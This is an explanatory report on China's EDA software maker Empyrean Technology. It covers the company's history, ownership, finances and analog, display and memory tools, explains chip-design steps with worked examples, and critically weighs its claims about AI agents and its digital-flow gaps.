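# Empyrean Technology and China's effort to replace Synopsys and Cadence

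## What is Empyrean, and what does chip-design software do?

Empyrean Technology (华大九天, or Huada Jiutian) is a Beijing company and China's largest maker of electronic design automation (EDA) software, which engineers use to design, simulate and check a chip before a factory makes it. The state-owned China Electronics Corporation (CEC) controls it, and its shares trade on ChiNext, the Shenzhen exchange's board for younger, fast-growing companies. It sells tools for analog circuits, memory, radio-frequency chips and display panels, as well as tools for chip factories and packaging and a growing set for digital chips. Three much larger firms, Synopsys and Cadence of the United States and the German-owned Siemens EDA, supply most of the world's EDA software and most of China's. Because the US has restricted that supply, developing a domestic alternative has become state policy in China, and Empyrean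 is the leading candidate.

### From an idea to manufacturing data

A large chip holds billions of transistors under many layers of metal wiring, far more than anyone could draw by hand or check by eye. Empyrean's chairman, Liu Weiping, divided the work into three stages in *华大九天董事长刘伟平：后摩尔时代工具革命 EDA开辟芯片设计新路径*, a September 2026 newspaper interview with 杨. Design turns an idea into a description of a circuit, implementation turns the circuit into layout data that a factory can use, and verification confirms that the layout fits the manufacturing process.

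To design a digital circuit that adds two numbers, an engineer writes a line or two of code in a hardware description language such as Verilog, rather than drawing transistors. The code states that the output equals the sum of the inputs, and the engineer runs it in a simulator to check that the sums are correct. A synthesis program then converts the code into a network of logic gates, chosen from a library of small ready-made circuits called standard cells. A place-and-route program positions the cells and draws the wires between them.

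The result is layers of shapes that need checking. One program finds shapes that are too narrow or too close together for the factory to print. Another reconstructs a circuit from the shapes and compares it with the one the designer intended. A timing program adds up the delay along each path, because a late signal causes a wrong result even when the logic is right. If a check fails, engineers change the design and run the checks again, often many times.

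Analog circuits handle signals that vary continuously, such as the voltage from a microphone, while digital circuits only distinguish 0 from 1. A digital gate tolerates some noise, since a voltage slightly off target still counts as a 1, but in an amplifier the same error goes straight into the output. Analog engineers therefore choose the dimensions of individual transistors, draw the circuit as a diagram, simulate its currents and voltages in detail, and do much of the layout by hand. Their circuits are small compared with digital ones, and they mainly need software that simulates accurately, while digital engineers need automation because their software makes millions of choices that no person will ever look at. Many chips contain both kinds of circuit.

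Most chip-design companies own no factory. They send the finished layout to a foundry, such as Taiwan's TSMC or China's SMIC, which manufactures chips for other firms. Engineers call this handover tape-out. Each generation of a foundry's technology is called a process node and has a name such as 28 nm or 7 nm. The number once referred to the size of features on the chip. On recent nodes it is mostly a label, with smaller numbers given to newer and denser processes.

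For each node, the foundry supplies a process design kit (PDK), which contains mathematical models of its transistors and the rules a layout must follow. A design tool that cannot read the PDK is useless for that node. Before tape-out, the design team runs a last round of checks, called signoff, with tools whose results the foundry trusts. A mistake missed at signoff can mean a new set of masks (the stencils that carry the layout onto the silicon) and months of delay, so engineers are slow to replace a signoff tool that has worked for them.

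### Why three suppliers hold the market

PDKs and signoff explain a good deal of the concentration. 吴 and 胡 (2025), analysts at China Galaxy Securities, write in *国产 EDA 并购潮涌，AI+先进制程驱动“芯片之母”崛起* that foundries and chip designers have limited time for EDA suppliers and spend it on the established ones. Those suppliers then hold the fullest process data and improve their tools as each new process develops. A small newcomer gets little of that data or that chance to improve, so its tools stay behind and the foundry has even less reason to work with it.

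A long run of takeovers also shaped the industry. Mentor Graphics, which Siemens later bought and renamed Siemens EDA, was founded in 1981, Synopsys in 1986 and Cadence in 1988. Cadence acquired the Verilog language in 1990 by buying the company that owned it. The Galaxy analysts count more than 80 acquisitions by Synopsys. One in 2002 gave it a complete chain of tools from circuit description to layout, and its $35 billion purchase of Ansys added engineering simulation.

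Synopsys is strongest in digital design and timing analysis, Cadence in analog and mixed-signal circuits, and Siemens in checking layouts. 吴 and 胡 also argue that a firm that licenses ready-made circuit blocks from one supplier usually has to take that supplier's tools as well. That seems too strong as a general rule, since design teams do mix suppliers, but this tying does make it harder for a newcomer to sell its tools.

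The research firm TrendForce estimated that Synopsys had 31% of the world market in 2024, Cadence 30% and Siemens EDA 13%, a total of 74%. For China in the same year, the research institute Askci gave them 32%, 29.1% and 16.6%. Adding the 4.8% held by Ansys, which Synopsys now owns, brings the three companies' share in China to 82.5%. Empyrean came fourth there with 5.9%. 吴 and 胡 reproduce both sets of figures.

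Empyrean's reported share of the Chinese market has hardly changed. For 2020, the brokerage analysts 田 and 邱 (2022) put it at about 5% in *国产 EDA 龙头的“势”与“术”*, and the trade journalist Gao gave 6%. Yet Empyrean's revenue nearly tripled between 2020 and 2024, from 415 million yuan to 1.222 billion, while the market grew by only about two-thirds in the series that the Galaxy analysts use, part of which is forecast. These figures cannot all be right. Dividing Empyrean's revenue by that market series gives a share of about 8% in 2024, so its share is probably between 5% and 8%, and the data do not support a more precise estimate.

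Liu told Yang that Chinese suppliers together hold about 20% of China's market and could reach at least half in three to five years. That 20% is high compared with Askci's breakdown for 2024, which leaves 14.2% for Empyrean and all the smaller suppliers combined, some of them foreign. Either Chinese firms gained share quickly in two years or Liu is counting differently.

Liu's forecast that the domestic share will rise from a fifth to half is bolder. 吴 and 胡 expect the Chinese market to be about 22 billion yuan in 2026. In a market that size, the rise would require another 6.7 billion yuan of domestic sales a year, about five times what Empyrean sold in 2025. Empyrean's sales grew by 8.4% that year, according to its annual report summary (*2025 年年度报告摘要*), and at that pace they would rise by half in five years. Liu sells these tools, and his forecast reads more like a target. Reaching it would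 take a more abrupt change, such as a lasting cutoff of the American products.

### From Panda to the stock market

China's chip-design software was once much closer to matching foreign products. During the Cold War, Western export controls kept the newest foreign design software out of the country, and around 1986 the government assembled more than 200 specialists from 17 organisations to write a Chinese system, Panda. It came out in 1993 with 28 tools and 1.8 million lines of code. According to 吴 and 胡, 20 organisations installed 55 copies and used them to develop nearly 200 kinds of chip. Panda cost a tenth as much as comparable products, and the analysts put China's lag at that time at about five years.

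The embargo had prompted Panda's development and also protected it from foreign competition. When the controls ended in 1994, Cadence and Synopsys entered China with low prices and free copies, and the prevailing view in the industry became that it was better to buy EDA software than to build it. Chinese EDA development stalled for about fifteen years. Funding resumed in 2008, when a national programme for core electronics, high-end chips and basic software included EDA.

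Empyrean was founded the following year. It is linked to Panda through the China Huada IC Design Center, the state design house associated with the system. "Huada" is part of Empyrean's Chinese name, Huada Jiutian. Liu had also worked on Panda. The brokers describe the connection slightly differently. 田 and 邱 call the Panda platform at Huada Electronics the company's predecessor, while 吴 and 胡 write that Empyrean took over Panda's technology.

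According to the draft prospectus of Empyrean (华大九天), *首次公开发行股票并在创业板上市招股说明书*, the company was founded as a legal entity on 26 May 2009 under the name Beijing Huada Jiutian Software. It later became a joint-stock company based on its accounts at 31 October 2020. Liu and a few others held shares in it as nominees from its founding until March 2016. Panda is connected to Empyrean through people and technology, but the company itself does not date from the 1980s.

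Empyrean listed on ChiNext on 29 July 2022 at 32.69 yuan a share, and Gao reported that the shares rose 120% on the first day. The 108.6 million new shares set out in the prospectus made up a fifth of the company after the offering and were worth about 3.5 billion yuan at the issue price.

### Who controls it

At the time of its prospectus, Empyrean had no controlling shareholder. CEC's subsidiaries held a large block of shares, but no owner could command a majority of the board. CEC took control of the board in December 2024, a week after the US Commerce Department put Empyrean on its Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive US technology. Four directors resigned and CEC went from two of the 11 board seats to six, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Empyrean Technology gives control to CEC after U.S. blacklisting*. CEC already held about 34% of the shares, according to TrendForce,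 and did not need to buy more.

On 29 April 2026 a CEC subsidiary bought another 737,200 Empyrean shares on the market, which raised the group's combined holding from 33.90% to 34.03%, according to a notice by Empyrean (华大九天), *关于持股5%以上股东权益变动比例触及1%刻度的公告* (2026). CEC presented the purchase as support for Empyrean's plan to build a complete set of tools.

In December 2025, Empyrean's board also agreed to take 250 million yuan of state capital from CEC as an entrusted loan (华大九天, *关于接受实际控制人以委托贷款方式拨付国有资本经营预算资金暨关联交易的公告*, 2025). The loan equals more than a quarter of the company's research and development spending that year.

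Another state investor, the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (the national chip fund), was selling in the same weeks. It held 8.34% at the end of 2025. Between 13 and 30 April 2026 it sold 5.47 million shares, reducing its stake from 8.00% to 7.00%, according to Huada Jiutian's *Announcement on Changes in Shareholder Equity of Over 5% Shareholders Touching 1%*. The sale did not affect CEC's control. The largest holder outside the CEC group at the end of 2025 was a Beijing investment partnership with just under 15%.

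### How it compares in size

Empyrean's revenue in 2024 was about $170 million, at 7.2 yuan to the dollar. Cadence's revenue that year was $4.64 billion, about 27 times as much, and Synopsys's was $6.13 billion in its 2024 financial year, about 36 times as much.

R&D spending matters more for catching up, and the gap there is narrower. Empyrean spent 859 million yuan on R&D in 2025, or 64.84% of revenue, according to its sustainability report (华大九天, 2026). Synopsys (2025) reported revenue of $7.05 billion for the year to October 2025, and 吴 and 胡 put its R&D at 35.15% of that. For Cadence, they say only that R&D was at least 30% of revenue, and the table applies that percentage to its 2024 revenue.

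| Company | Year | Revenue | R&D | R&D as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empyrean | 2025 | $184 million | $119 million | 64.84% |
| Synopsys | to October 2025 | $7,054 million | about $2,480 million | 35.15% |
| Cadence | 2024 | $4,641 million | at least $1,390 million | over 30% |

Synopsys therefore outspent Empyrean on R&D by about 21 to 1. This ratio somewhat overstates the gap in spending on chip-design tools, because some of Synopsys's R&D goes into its other sources of revenue, circuit blocks and Ansys, the latter of which brought in $757 million. Salaries are also lower in China. The gap would still be very large after generous allowances for both. Empyrean had 1,077 people in R&D at the end of 2025, and 吴 and 胡 count only about 6,000 EDA developers in all of China.

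Empyrean also has little room to spend more out of its own earnings. Its 2025 net profit was 61 million yuan, down 44% from the year before. Without one-off items, it reported a loss of 9.8 million, after a loss of 57 million in 2024. The company has long received state support. From 2018 to 2020, government subsidies and tax refunds equalled 68% to 95% of its yearly pre-tax profit, according to its prospectus. The R&D budget also has to cover many products. By Liu's count, taking a chip from design through packaging and testing requires more than 60 core tools. He told Yang that Empyrean had usable products for 80% of the range and would develop or buy the rest, which includes parts of the digital flow.

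## How do Empyrean's analog and flat-panel tools work, and how good are they?

Empyrean's strongest products are for full-custom design, in which engineers place and connect most of the devices themselves. This category includes analog, memory, radio-frequency and display circuits. Empyrean claims in its half-year report for 2025 (华大九天) to be the only Chinese company with a complete set of analog tools. Its later sustainability report (华大九天) lists 14 kinds of tool in that set. Aether, ALPS, Argus and RCExplorer cover the basic path from diagram to checked layout, and all four names were still current in the company's April 2026 filings.

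### An amplifier, from diagram to checked layout

Suppose an engineer needs an amplifier that makes a sensor's signal 100 times larger. She starts in Aether's schematic editor with targets for gain, speed and power. She picks transistors, resistors and capacitors from the foundry's process design kit (PDK), sets their dimensions and connects them. Aether then produces a netlist, a text file listing every device and what it connects to. A transistor that is slightly too narrow is harder to spot than a missing connection, because the diagram looks fine and the amplifier merely falls short of its target gain.

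ALPS, the circuit simulator, takes the netlist, the PDK's device models and a test signal, and calculates the voltage at every point in the circuit over time. The engineer can then see the amplifier's gain and whether its output settles or starts to oscillate. She changes a device's dimensions and simulates again, as many times as needed. The results depend on the foundry's models. An amplifier that works at room temperature may still fail in a hot car.

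Next she uses Aether's layout editor to draw each device and wire as shapes on the chip's layers. A typical problem at this stage is mismatch. Many amplifiers compare two inputs using a pair of identical transistors. If one is nearer a source of heat, the two behave differently, and the amplifier produces an output even when its inputs are equal. Engineers therefore draw such pairs symmetrically, often splitting each transistor into pieces and interleaving them.

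Argus then runs the two layout checks. Design-rule checking (DRC) finds breaches of the foundry's rules, and layout-versus-schematic checking (LVS) finds differences from the original netlist, such as two wires that touch by accident. False alarms waste the engineer's time, and a missed error can reach the factory.

A layout can pass both checks and still not work, because the schematic treats wires as perfect conductors. Real wires have resistance, and two wires side by side form a small capacitor. RCExplorer calculates these "parasitic" values from the layout and a description of the process's layers, and writes a much larger netlist that includes them. For example, a point in the amplifier with a resistance of 1 megaohm and a capacitance of 5 femtofarads starts to lose signal at about 32 MHz. If a badly routed wire adds 20 femtofarads, the frequency falls to about 6 MHz. If the extraction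 tool gets the capacitance wrong, designers won't see the problem until the chip comes back from the factory.

So the engineer runs ALPS again on the extracted netlist. If the amplifier now misses its targets, she has to find which of perhaps thousands of parasitic elements is responsible. Empyrean (华大九天) reported that in 2025 it added a function to ALPS to shorten that search by matching points in the extracted circuit to points in the original. Patron then checks for excessive voltage drops in the wiring and for currents dense enough to wear out the metal. Polas analyzes the reliability of power devices.

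### What the simulator calculates

ALPS belongs to a family of programs that goes back to SPICE, which the University of California, Berkeley, released in the early 1970s. They all rest on one rule: the currents flowing into any point of a circuit must add up to zero. The current through a capacitor depends on how fast its voltage changes, so the rule gives a set of differential equations:

C · dv/dt + i(v) = s(t)

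Here v is the list of voltages at all the points, C holds the capacitances, i(v) is the current through the transistors and resistors, and s(t) is the input. For a real circuit no formula gives the answer, so the simulator moves forward in small time steps of length h. In the simplest method, it replaces the rate of change with a difference:

C · (v_new − v_old)/h + i(v_new) = s(t_new)

A 1-picofarad capacitor charging through a 1-kiloohm resistor from a 1-volt supply reaches 0.0952 volts after 0.1 nanoseconds. A simulator that covers this time in one step calculates 0.0909 volts, while ten steps of 0.01 nanoseconds give 0.0947. Smaller steps are more accurate but take longer to compute, so simulators adjust the step size as they run, taking smaller ones where voltages change fast.

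Transistors complicate each step because their current is not proportional to voltage. The simulator starts with a guess at the new voltages, calculates how far the currents are from balancing, replaces each transistor's curve with a straight line near the guess, and solves the resulting linear equations for a better guess. This process, called Newton's method, usually takes a few rounds, but sometimes the guesses never settle and the run fails.

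In each round, the simulator solves a matrix equation with about one row per point in the circuit. A matrix for 100,000 points has 10 billion entries, but nearly all are zero because each point connects to only a few others. Good solvers store and process only the nonzero entries. Parasitic extraction makes the matrix harder to solve because it adds many points and links wires that are separate in the schematic.

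Engineers also have to repeat the whole calculation under different conditions. Foundries usually provide models for typical transistors and for fast and slow extremes, known as process corners. Testing five corners at three supply voltages and three temperatures takes 45 runs. If each run takes four hours, one machine needs 180 hours, or seven and a half days, to finish the set. A simulator three times as fast would take two and a half days. Running the jobs in parallel also saves time, but it requires more computers and often more licences.

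### What graphics processors add

Graphics processors (GPUs) do many similar calculations at once. They can evaluate thousands of transistors together, because each transistor's current depends only on the voltages around it. Solving the matrix is harder to do in parallel, because many steps have to wait for earlier ones.

ALPS-GT is the GPU version of Empyrean's simulator, but the company's most specific speed figures are for ALPS RF, its radio-frequency simulator. Empyrean claims that ALPS RF runs more than ten times faster on GPUs, and that simulations of extracted radio-frequency chips, which normally take one to two weeks, finish within eight hours. Going from one or two weeks of continuous running to eight hours is a speed-up of 21 to 42 times, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure. The weeks may include engineers' time, or the two figures may come from different circuits.

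The company gives neither the hardware nor the accuracy for either figure. Accuracy matters because any simulator runs faster if it takes larger time steps or accepts larger errors in the balance of currents. A fair test would use the same circuit and the same permitted error, and compare a GPU with a modern many-core processor rather than a single core. Empyrean also claims a "ten times" speedup for Liberal GT, a GPU tool that measures the timing of standard cells, but describes the baseline only as "traditional" processors. According to 快科技's *国产EDA杀入Agent赛道！华大九天让芯片设计7×24小时不熄火* (2026), Empyrean announced ALPS VX in October 2026 with simulation three times as fast, again without giving a baseline.

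### Why a display panel is different

A display panel is also a circuit, with thin-film transistors on glass or plastic instead of silicon. Designing one is similar enough to analog design that Empyrean built its panel tools on its analog ones. The panel flow has the same steps and uses versions of the analog tools called AetherFPD, ArgusFPD and RCExplorerFPD, but panel design has different difficulties.

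The most obvious is repetition over a huge area. A 4K panel has 3840 × 2160 × 3, or about 24.9 million, subpixels, the red, green and blue elements that make up the image. With just three transistors in each, that is about 75 million transistors, nearly all in copies of the same small circuit. A good tool stores the circuit once and tracks where the copies go, but any flaw in the circuit is repeated in every copy.

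Wires on a panel can be a metre long, while those on a chip are rarely longer than a few centimetres. For example, if a wire across a television has 5 kiloohms of resistance and 200 picofarads of capacitance, its far end takes about half a microsecond to get most of the way to a new voltage. A television showing 120 images a second has under four microseconds for each of its 2,160 rows. If the delay were much longer, the far side of the screen would look different from the near side, so accurate extraction matters as much here as in the amplifier.

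Phone and watch screens also have rounded corners and camera holes, which break the regular grid. Designers have to fit circuits along curved edges, route wires of different lengths around them, and even out the wires' resistance so that no part of the screen looks darker. This is slow to do by hand. In 2025 Empyrean introduced AndesFPD OPanel, which automatically generates layouts for irregular OLED panels. The company says it cuts the work from four to six weeks to less than one week.

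Empyrean says that over 90% of Chinese panel makers use its full display flow, along with the top four device makers and leading panel and device companies abroad. It names none of them in its annual report summary. In the same summary, it says its signoff method for very large panels has raised yield, the share of panels that come out usable, by 2–5% and halved design time. There is no outside check on any of these figures, but the 90% is at least plausible, because China has the world's largest panel industry and a false claim about so few companies would be easy for them to contradict.

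Empyrean got ahead in flat-panel tools and not in digital chips most likely because no separate foundry stands between the toolmaker and its customer. Panel makers generally design their panels and run their own factories, so the company that chooses the software also has the process data, and Empyrean only had to convince that company. The market is also small compared with chip design, which probably gave Synopsys and Cadence less reason to compete for it.

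### Memory and radio-frequency chips

Memory designs are repetitive, like panels, and need precision, like analog circuits. In August 2025 Empyrean launched what Chinese media called the country's first complete design flow for mass-produced Flash and DRAM, the two main kinds of memory chip, according to TrendForce's *Empyrean Reportedly Unveils China’s First Full-Process EDA Platform for Memory Chip Production* (2025). Empyrean added a function to Aether's layout editor for copying repeated blocks, and a separate fast simulator, ALPS FS, handles the large arrays.

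Rare failures are hard to simulate. A one-gigabit memory has about a billion cells, so even a failure rate of one in a billion, or roughly six sigma, leaves about one bad cell per chip. Finding such a failure by simulating random variations would take around a billion runs. ALPS FS uses machine learning to estimate the failure rate from far fewer runs. Empyrean says this keeps the accuracy, but it gives no error figure. It also says leading memory companies use the flow on a large scale, but it doesn't name them.

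At radio frequencies, a wire can act as an antenna, and simple resistances and capacitances no longer describe it well. Designers need an electromagnetic simulator to calculate the fields around it. Empyrean calls its radio-frequency design flow the only complete one in China, but it gets the electromagnetic simulator from partners. In 2025 it integrated a Chinese partner's 3D simulator and added tools for designing the acoustic filters that separate frequency bands in phones.

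### AI functions and the "four weeks to one" claim

Liu, the chairman, told Yang that six of the 11 tools Empyrean launched in 2025 were AI-related tools for full-custom design. One of these, Andes AMS, places and routes analog circuits that contain a little digital logic, and Empyrean says it at least doubles design efficiency. Aether Coder uses a language model to write scripts for Aether, whose programming interface has 12,000 functions. ArgusFPD Triage AI sorts through the errors that a panel check reports, using image recognition and a language model that reads the error messages. Empyrean says it filters out 98% of false alarms of the same type and takes under 30 minutes per 10,000 entries. The company gives no figure for how many real errors the tool also discards, which is just as important.

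Empyrean says an AI agent cut the time for a display-panel layout task from four weeks to one. Liu gave the figure in a speech about AI agents at a chip industry fair, and ITBear科技资讯's *华大九天刘伟平：AI赋能EDA 开启芯片设计“人指挥智能体”新纪元* (2026) ties it to Andes FPD, which generates layouts automatically. No outside measurement accompanied the figure. The claim spread abroad in September 2026, sometimes with less detail. PurePC's *Chiński gigant EDA stawia na agentową AI* (2026), for instance, attributed it to the company but didn't name the task in its headline or summary.

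"Agent" also seems to be the wrong word. An agent plans a task, runs other tools and reacts to what they return, whereas Andes FPD is a layout generator. Empyrean had already introduced it by August 2025, with the very similar claim that it cut four to six weeks of work to less than one. The saving may well be real, since drawing thousands of slightly different shapes along a curve is an obvious job to automate, but it is poor evidence that agents can design chips.

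Empyrean announced its agent platform, .aix, in October 2026, built on Chinese open-source language models. 快科技 reported that Custom.aix, the analog version, cuts weeks or months of parameter tuning and layout to less than a day, reduces design iterations by 60%, and makes power, performance and area more than five times better. The last figure is doubtful, because power, speed and area trade off against each other and an experienced engineer's amplifier can't usually be improved fivefold. The display version, FPD.aix, supposedly cuts a week of an expert's work to less than a day. On 1 December, 东方财富网's *华大九天与国产头部大模型企业开展“AI+EDA”战略合作* (2026) reported a further partnership on agents with a leading Chinese model developer that Empyrean did not name.

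None of this puts Empyrean ahead of its rivals. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) describes agents from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens that are largely built on Nvidia's technology and still depend on the older tools underneath. Liu expects the same of his own products. He told 杨 that agents would take over design and optimisation, while simulators and signoff tools would keep their present form and still need human judgement. If he is right, a better agent cannot make up for a weak simulator or a checker the foundry doesn't trust.

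### Are the tools world class?

Liu also said that Empyrean's analog, radio-frequency and memory tools had become world-class, with several in the top tier globally. Foundry certification is the best available test of this, since a foundry has its own reasons to reject a tool that gives wrong answers. Empyrean's annual report summary lists three certified tools, with certification for the same process nodes as eight months earlier.

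| Tool | Job | Foundry-certified nodes listed |
|---|---|---|
| Aether | Schematic and layout editing | None |
| ALPS | Circuit simulation | 8, 5 and 4 nm |
| Argus | DRC and LVS | 28 nm |
| RCExplorer | Parasitic extraction | None |
| Patron | Voltage drop and current density | 14 nm |

ALPS is a serious simulator, good enough for 4 nm. Empyrean does not name the foundries that certified it, but Samsung sells a process called 8 nm and TSMC does not, so at least the 8 nm certificate probably comes from Samsung.

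An engineer could simulate her amplifier in ALPS at 4 nm, but on this evidence she would need another company's tool to check the layout. Empyrean's checking tool is certified only at 28 nm, and the list gives no node for extraction, so the certificates don't show that Empyrean has a complete 4 nm analog flow. Customers can use uncertified tools, and Empyrean says that Argus is the standard DRC tool for tape-outs at a leading Chinese foundry and has helped thousands of chips through signoff. That would be strong evidence if the foundry confirmed it.

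A 28 nm process is enough for much analog work. Power-management chips and many sensor circuits use older, larger processes, because shrinking these circuits brings little benefit and newer transistors tolerate less voltage. The 28 nm limit matters more for the analog blocks inside a phone processor or an AI chip, which have to use the same advanced process as the digital logic around them.

Empyrean covers most Chinese foundry processes but not all, which is a problem for designers who use the others. In August 2025 it expected its analog tools to support over 80% of the main domestic processes by the end of the year. In April 2026 it reported that the PDKs it had developed covered over 70% of domestic foundries' nodes. The two figures may count different things, so the lower one doesn't necessarily mean Empyrean missed its target.

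Eight Empyrean tools, including all four in the amplifier's path, also have certificates under the ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 safety standards, which allow their use for the most safety-critical car chips. These certificates address the risk that a faulty tool introduces or misses a design error. Neither they nor the Chinese industry award that ALPS won in 2025 is a measure of speed or accuracy relative to Cadence's tools.

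Customer numbers suggest that chip designers do use Empyrean's tools. Liu told Yang that the company has more than 700 customers worldwide and that they used its tools to develop over 4,000 kinds of chip in 2025. But the customer count includes both companies that bought one simulator and any that replaced Cadence altogether, which would be much stronger evidence of quality. Independent benchmarks would resolve much of the uncertainty, but they are scarce throughout the industry, partly because EDA licences commonly forbid customers to publish them.

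"World class" is therefore a fair description of ALPS, and probably of the display tools, which Liu did not include in his list. It is too generous for the analog flow as a whole at advanced nodes. The memory and radio-frequency flows may also be world class, but the evidence comes from Empyrean's own statements about customers it does not name.

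## Why is advanced digital design harder, and how is Empyrean filling the gaps?

For a phone processor or an AI chip, software has to automate nearly all the design choices that analog engineers make by hand. Empyrean sells programs for much of this work, but for placement and routing, the step that produces the layout, it was still buying small stakes in other companies in autumn 2026.

### The steps of the digital flow

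Logic synthesis has to find a network of gates that is fast enough without wasting area or power. For example, a simple circuit for adding two 64-bit numbers passes the carry from one digit to the next, so it can't finish the last digit until the carry has passed through the other 63. A faster adder works out many carries at once but needs more gates. A good synthesis tool uses the faster adder only where the chip's speed depends on it.

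Test insertion prepares the chip for the factory's testers, which can only reach its outer connections. The software links the chip's registers (cells that store one bit between clock ticks) into long chains. The tester pushes a known pattern into the chains, runs the chip for a tick and reads out the result. The chains add wires and gates that designers have to account for in every later step.

Placement and routing is probably the hardest step to automate well. The program may have to position tens of millions of cells and connect them through a dozen or more layers of metal. Moving one cell to shorten a slow wire pushes its neighbours aside and lengthens their wires. No computer could search all the possible layouts, so these programs depend on methods that their developers have refined over decades of work on customers' designs.

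Timing analysis depends on power analysis, which calculates how far the supply voltage drops on its way to each cell. For example, a chip that uses 100 watts at 0.75 volts draws 133 amps, so a resistance of just 0.2 milliohms in the supply lowers the voltage by 27 millivolts, or 3.6%. The cells then switch more slowly, so an error in power analysis causes an error in timing analysis. Physical signoff runs the same layout checks as the analog flow, but on billions of shapes.

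Meanwhile, other engineers do functional verification, which checks that the design does what its specification requires. Ordinary simulation soon becomes too slow for this. If starting an operating system takes 10 billion clock cycles, a simulator running 1,000 cycles a second would need 116 days. An emulator, a cabinet of special hardware configured to behave like the chip, might run a million cycles a second and finish in under three hours. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that a circuit can never break a stated rule.

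Empyrean has its own tools for several of these steps. Its power-analysis tool, HimaEMIR, received a major upgrade in 2026, according to 中财网's *华大九天AI+3DIC双轮驱动 国产EDA加速替代* (2026), a summary of a broker's note. 吴's *WAIC 2026 的 “隐形主角”* (2026) covers Empyrean's formal-verification tool, HimaFormal MC.

| Step | What Empyrean has | Supported node |
|---|---|---|
| Logic synthesis | Own tool, ApexSyn; Easy-Logic would add optimisation | Not given |
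| Test insertion | Probably a gap | – |
| Placement and routing | Small stakes in two developers, 芯行纪 and 亿方联创 | Not given |
| Timing analysis and repair | Own tools, XTime and XTop | 5 nm for some digital tools, without a breakdown |
| Power analysis | Own tool, HimaEMIR | Not given |
| Physical signoff | Own tool, Argus | 28 nm (certified) |
| Functional verification | Own tool, HimaFormal MC; a stake in HyperS2C for emulation | Mostly independent of node |

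### How a 3% error breaks a chip

A chip running at 2 GHz has 500 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per clock cycle. In that time, a bit has to leave one register, pass through gates and wires, and reach the next register. Suppose the sending register takes 40 ps, the gates and wires take 430 ps, and the receiving register needs the bit to hold steady for 20 ps before the next tick:

500 − (40 + 430 + 20) = 10 ps

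Engineers call the remaining 10 ps "slack." If the gates and wires are 3% slower than the software calculated, they take 443 ps and the slack becomes minus 3 ps. The receiving register may then store the wrong bit.

Running the chip slightly slower, at 1.98 GHz, would make this path work again. But the slowest of millions of paths limits the speed of the whole chip, and the next one may be worse. Slowing the clock also doesn't fix every timing error. At any clock speed, a bit that arrives too early can replace the previous one before the receiving register has safely stored it. Fixing that requires a new set of masks.

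Engineers could instead guard against a broken chip by adding 3% to every calculated delay. The path above would then fail the check, and the software would swap in larger cells that use more power. It would do the same on many other paths that were already fine, so the chip would be worse than one designed with an accurate timing tool.

Accuracy is also harder to achieve at advanced nodes. The wires are thinner, so they have more resistance, and they lie closer together, so a signal in one disturbs its neighbours. Supply voltages are low enough that a small drop noticeably slows a cell. On a 28 nm microcontroller running at 200 MHz, designers can often cover most of these effects by leaving a 10% margin.

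### Why a new tool struggles to win the foundry's trust

The 430 ps in the example depends on foundry data. To predict it, engineers simulate each standard cell with the foundry's transistor models and record its delay for different loads, voltages and temperatures. Empyrean's Liberal does this. Engineers also need the thickness and spacing of every metal layer to calculate how the wires affect the timing. Only the foundry can compare the predictions with measurements from its test chips before customers commit their designs.

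To certify a tool, a foundry typically runs it on reference designs and compares the results with measured chips or with a tool it already trusts. While a node is still in development, the foundry's engineers have to repeat this work whenever the models change, so they tend to do it only for tools their customers already use. Low prices don't help a newcomer much, because one failed set of masks can cost a customer more than it saved on licences.

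The problem is worse for digital tools than for analog ones because digital tools take longer to test. An analog team can try a new simulator on one amplifier and compare its results with the old simulator's the same afternoon. To test a new router, a team has to run it on whole blocks of a real chip and repeat every later check. That takes weeks, which few teams can spare during a project.

In response, Empyrean is developing PDKs with Chinese foundries. Liu told 杨 that these kits had broken down a barrier around China's advanced processes. The kits cover over 70% of domestic foundries' nodes, but that does not establish the claim, because a foundry with ten nodes from 350 nm to 7 nm would reach 70% if only its seven oldest had kits. Digital design also needs cell libraries, routing rules and certified signoff files, which a count of PDKs does not measure.

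### Does Empyrean have 80% of the tools?

Liu's claim that Empyrean has mature, usable tools for 80% of about 60 core types has a similar weakness. Taken literally, that means about 48 types, leaving about 12 without such tools. Placement and routing might count as only one or two of the 60, but no large digital chip can be manufactured without them.

Empyrean's own announcements support this. Five weeks after Liu's interview appeared, the company announced an investment to quickly fill its gap in placement-and-routing tools. 陈 (2026) reported in *瞄准布局布线环节 国产EDA龙头华大九天1.49亿元参股芯行纪* that Empyrean acknowledged Chinese tools for this step still lag behind international ones. Later that month, Empyrean described hardware emulation as another shortcoming.

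A count of tool types also gives Argus, certified at 28 nm, the same weight as a checker that a foundry has certified at 3 nm. And a company can have a good program for every step without having a good flow, because the programs can disagree. Suppose the router estimates a path's slack at 10 ps and the signoff tool calculates minus 3 ps. Engineers then have to repair the path by hand or rerun the router, and a large chip may have thousands of such disagreements. Synopsys and Cadence have each spent years making their own programs agree.

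Liu did not say how many chips at each node customers have taken from code to tape-out using only Chinese tools, which would be a more useful number. Sales are a weak substitute, but they don't suggest rapid adoption. *华大九天的EDA拼图* (杳, 2026) reports that Empyrean's software revenue fell by 1.63% in 2025, to 1.075 billion yuan, while its technical services grew by 75%. In the first half of 2026, software sales grew by only 4.89%. Customers can take years to test a new tool, so slow sales do not prove that the tools are bad. The 80% may well be right as a count of products, but it is a poor guide to how much of an advanced digital chip customers can design with Empyrean's tools.

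### Buying the missing tools

Empyrean began buying digital technology soon after its stock market listing. In 2022 it agreed to pay $10 million in cash for XinDA, a loss-making Hong Kong firm that a former Cadence engineer had founded four years earlier. XinDA specialised in software for digital and mixed-signal circuits and embedded memories, and Empyrean wanted it to fill gaps in its digital and chip-factory tools, according to South China Morning Post's *China's top chip design tool maker acquires loss-making Hong Kong software firm*. Empyrean completed the purchase and later bought 阿卡思微, a formal-verification specialist.

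Empyrean's next plan, proposed in March 2025, was much bigger: to buy all of Xpeedic, a Shanghai company that has more than 200 research staff and makes simulators for both chips and their packaging. Tang (2025), in *China’s Empyrean Soars on Plan to Take Over Fellow Chip Design Tool*, reported that Empyrean would pay in cash and shares and that Xpeedic expected 2024 revenue of 256 million yuan, about a fifth of Empyrean's own. Empyrean abandoned the deal in July, as DoNews reported on the 9th. Xpeedic is still independent, and in October 2026 it released a PDK for 3D chips and a platform for simulating optical and electrical circuits together, according to 界面's *芯和半导体发布EDA2027版本，AI for EDA走向平台化* (2026).

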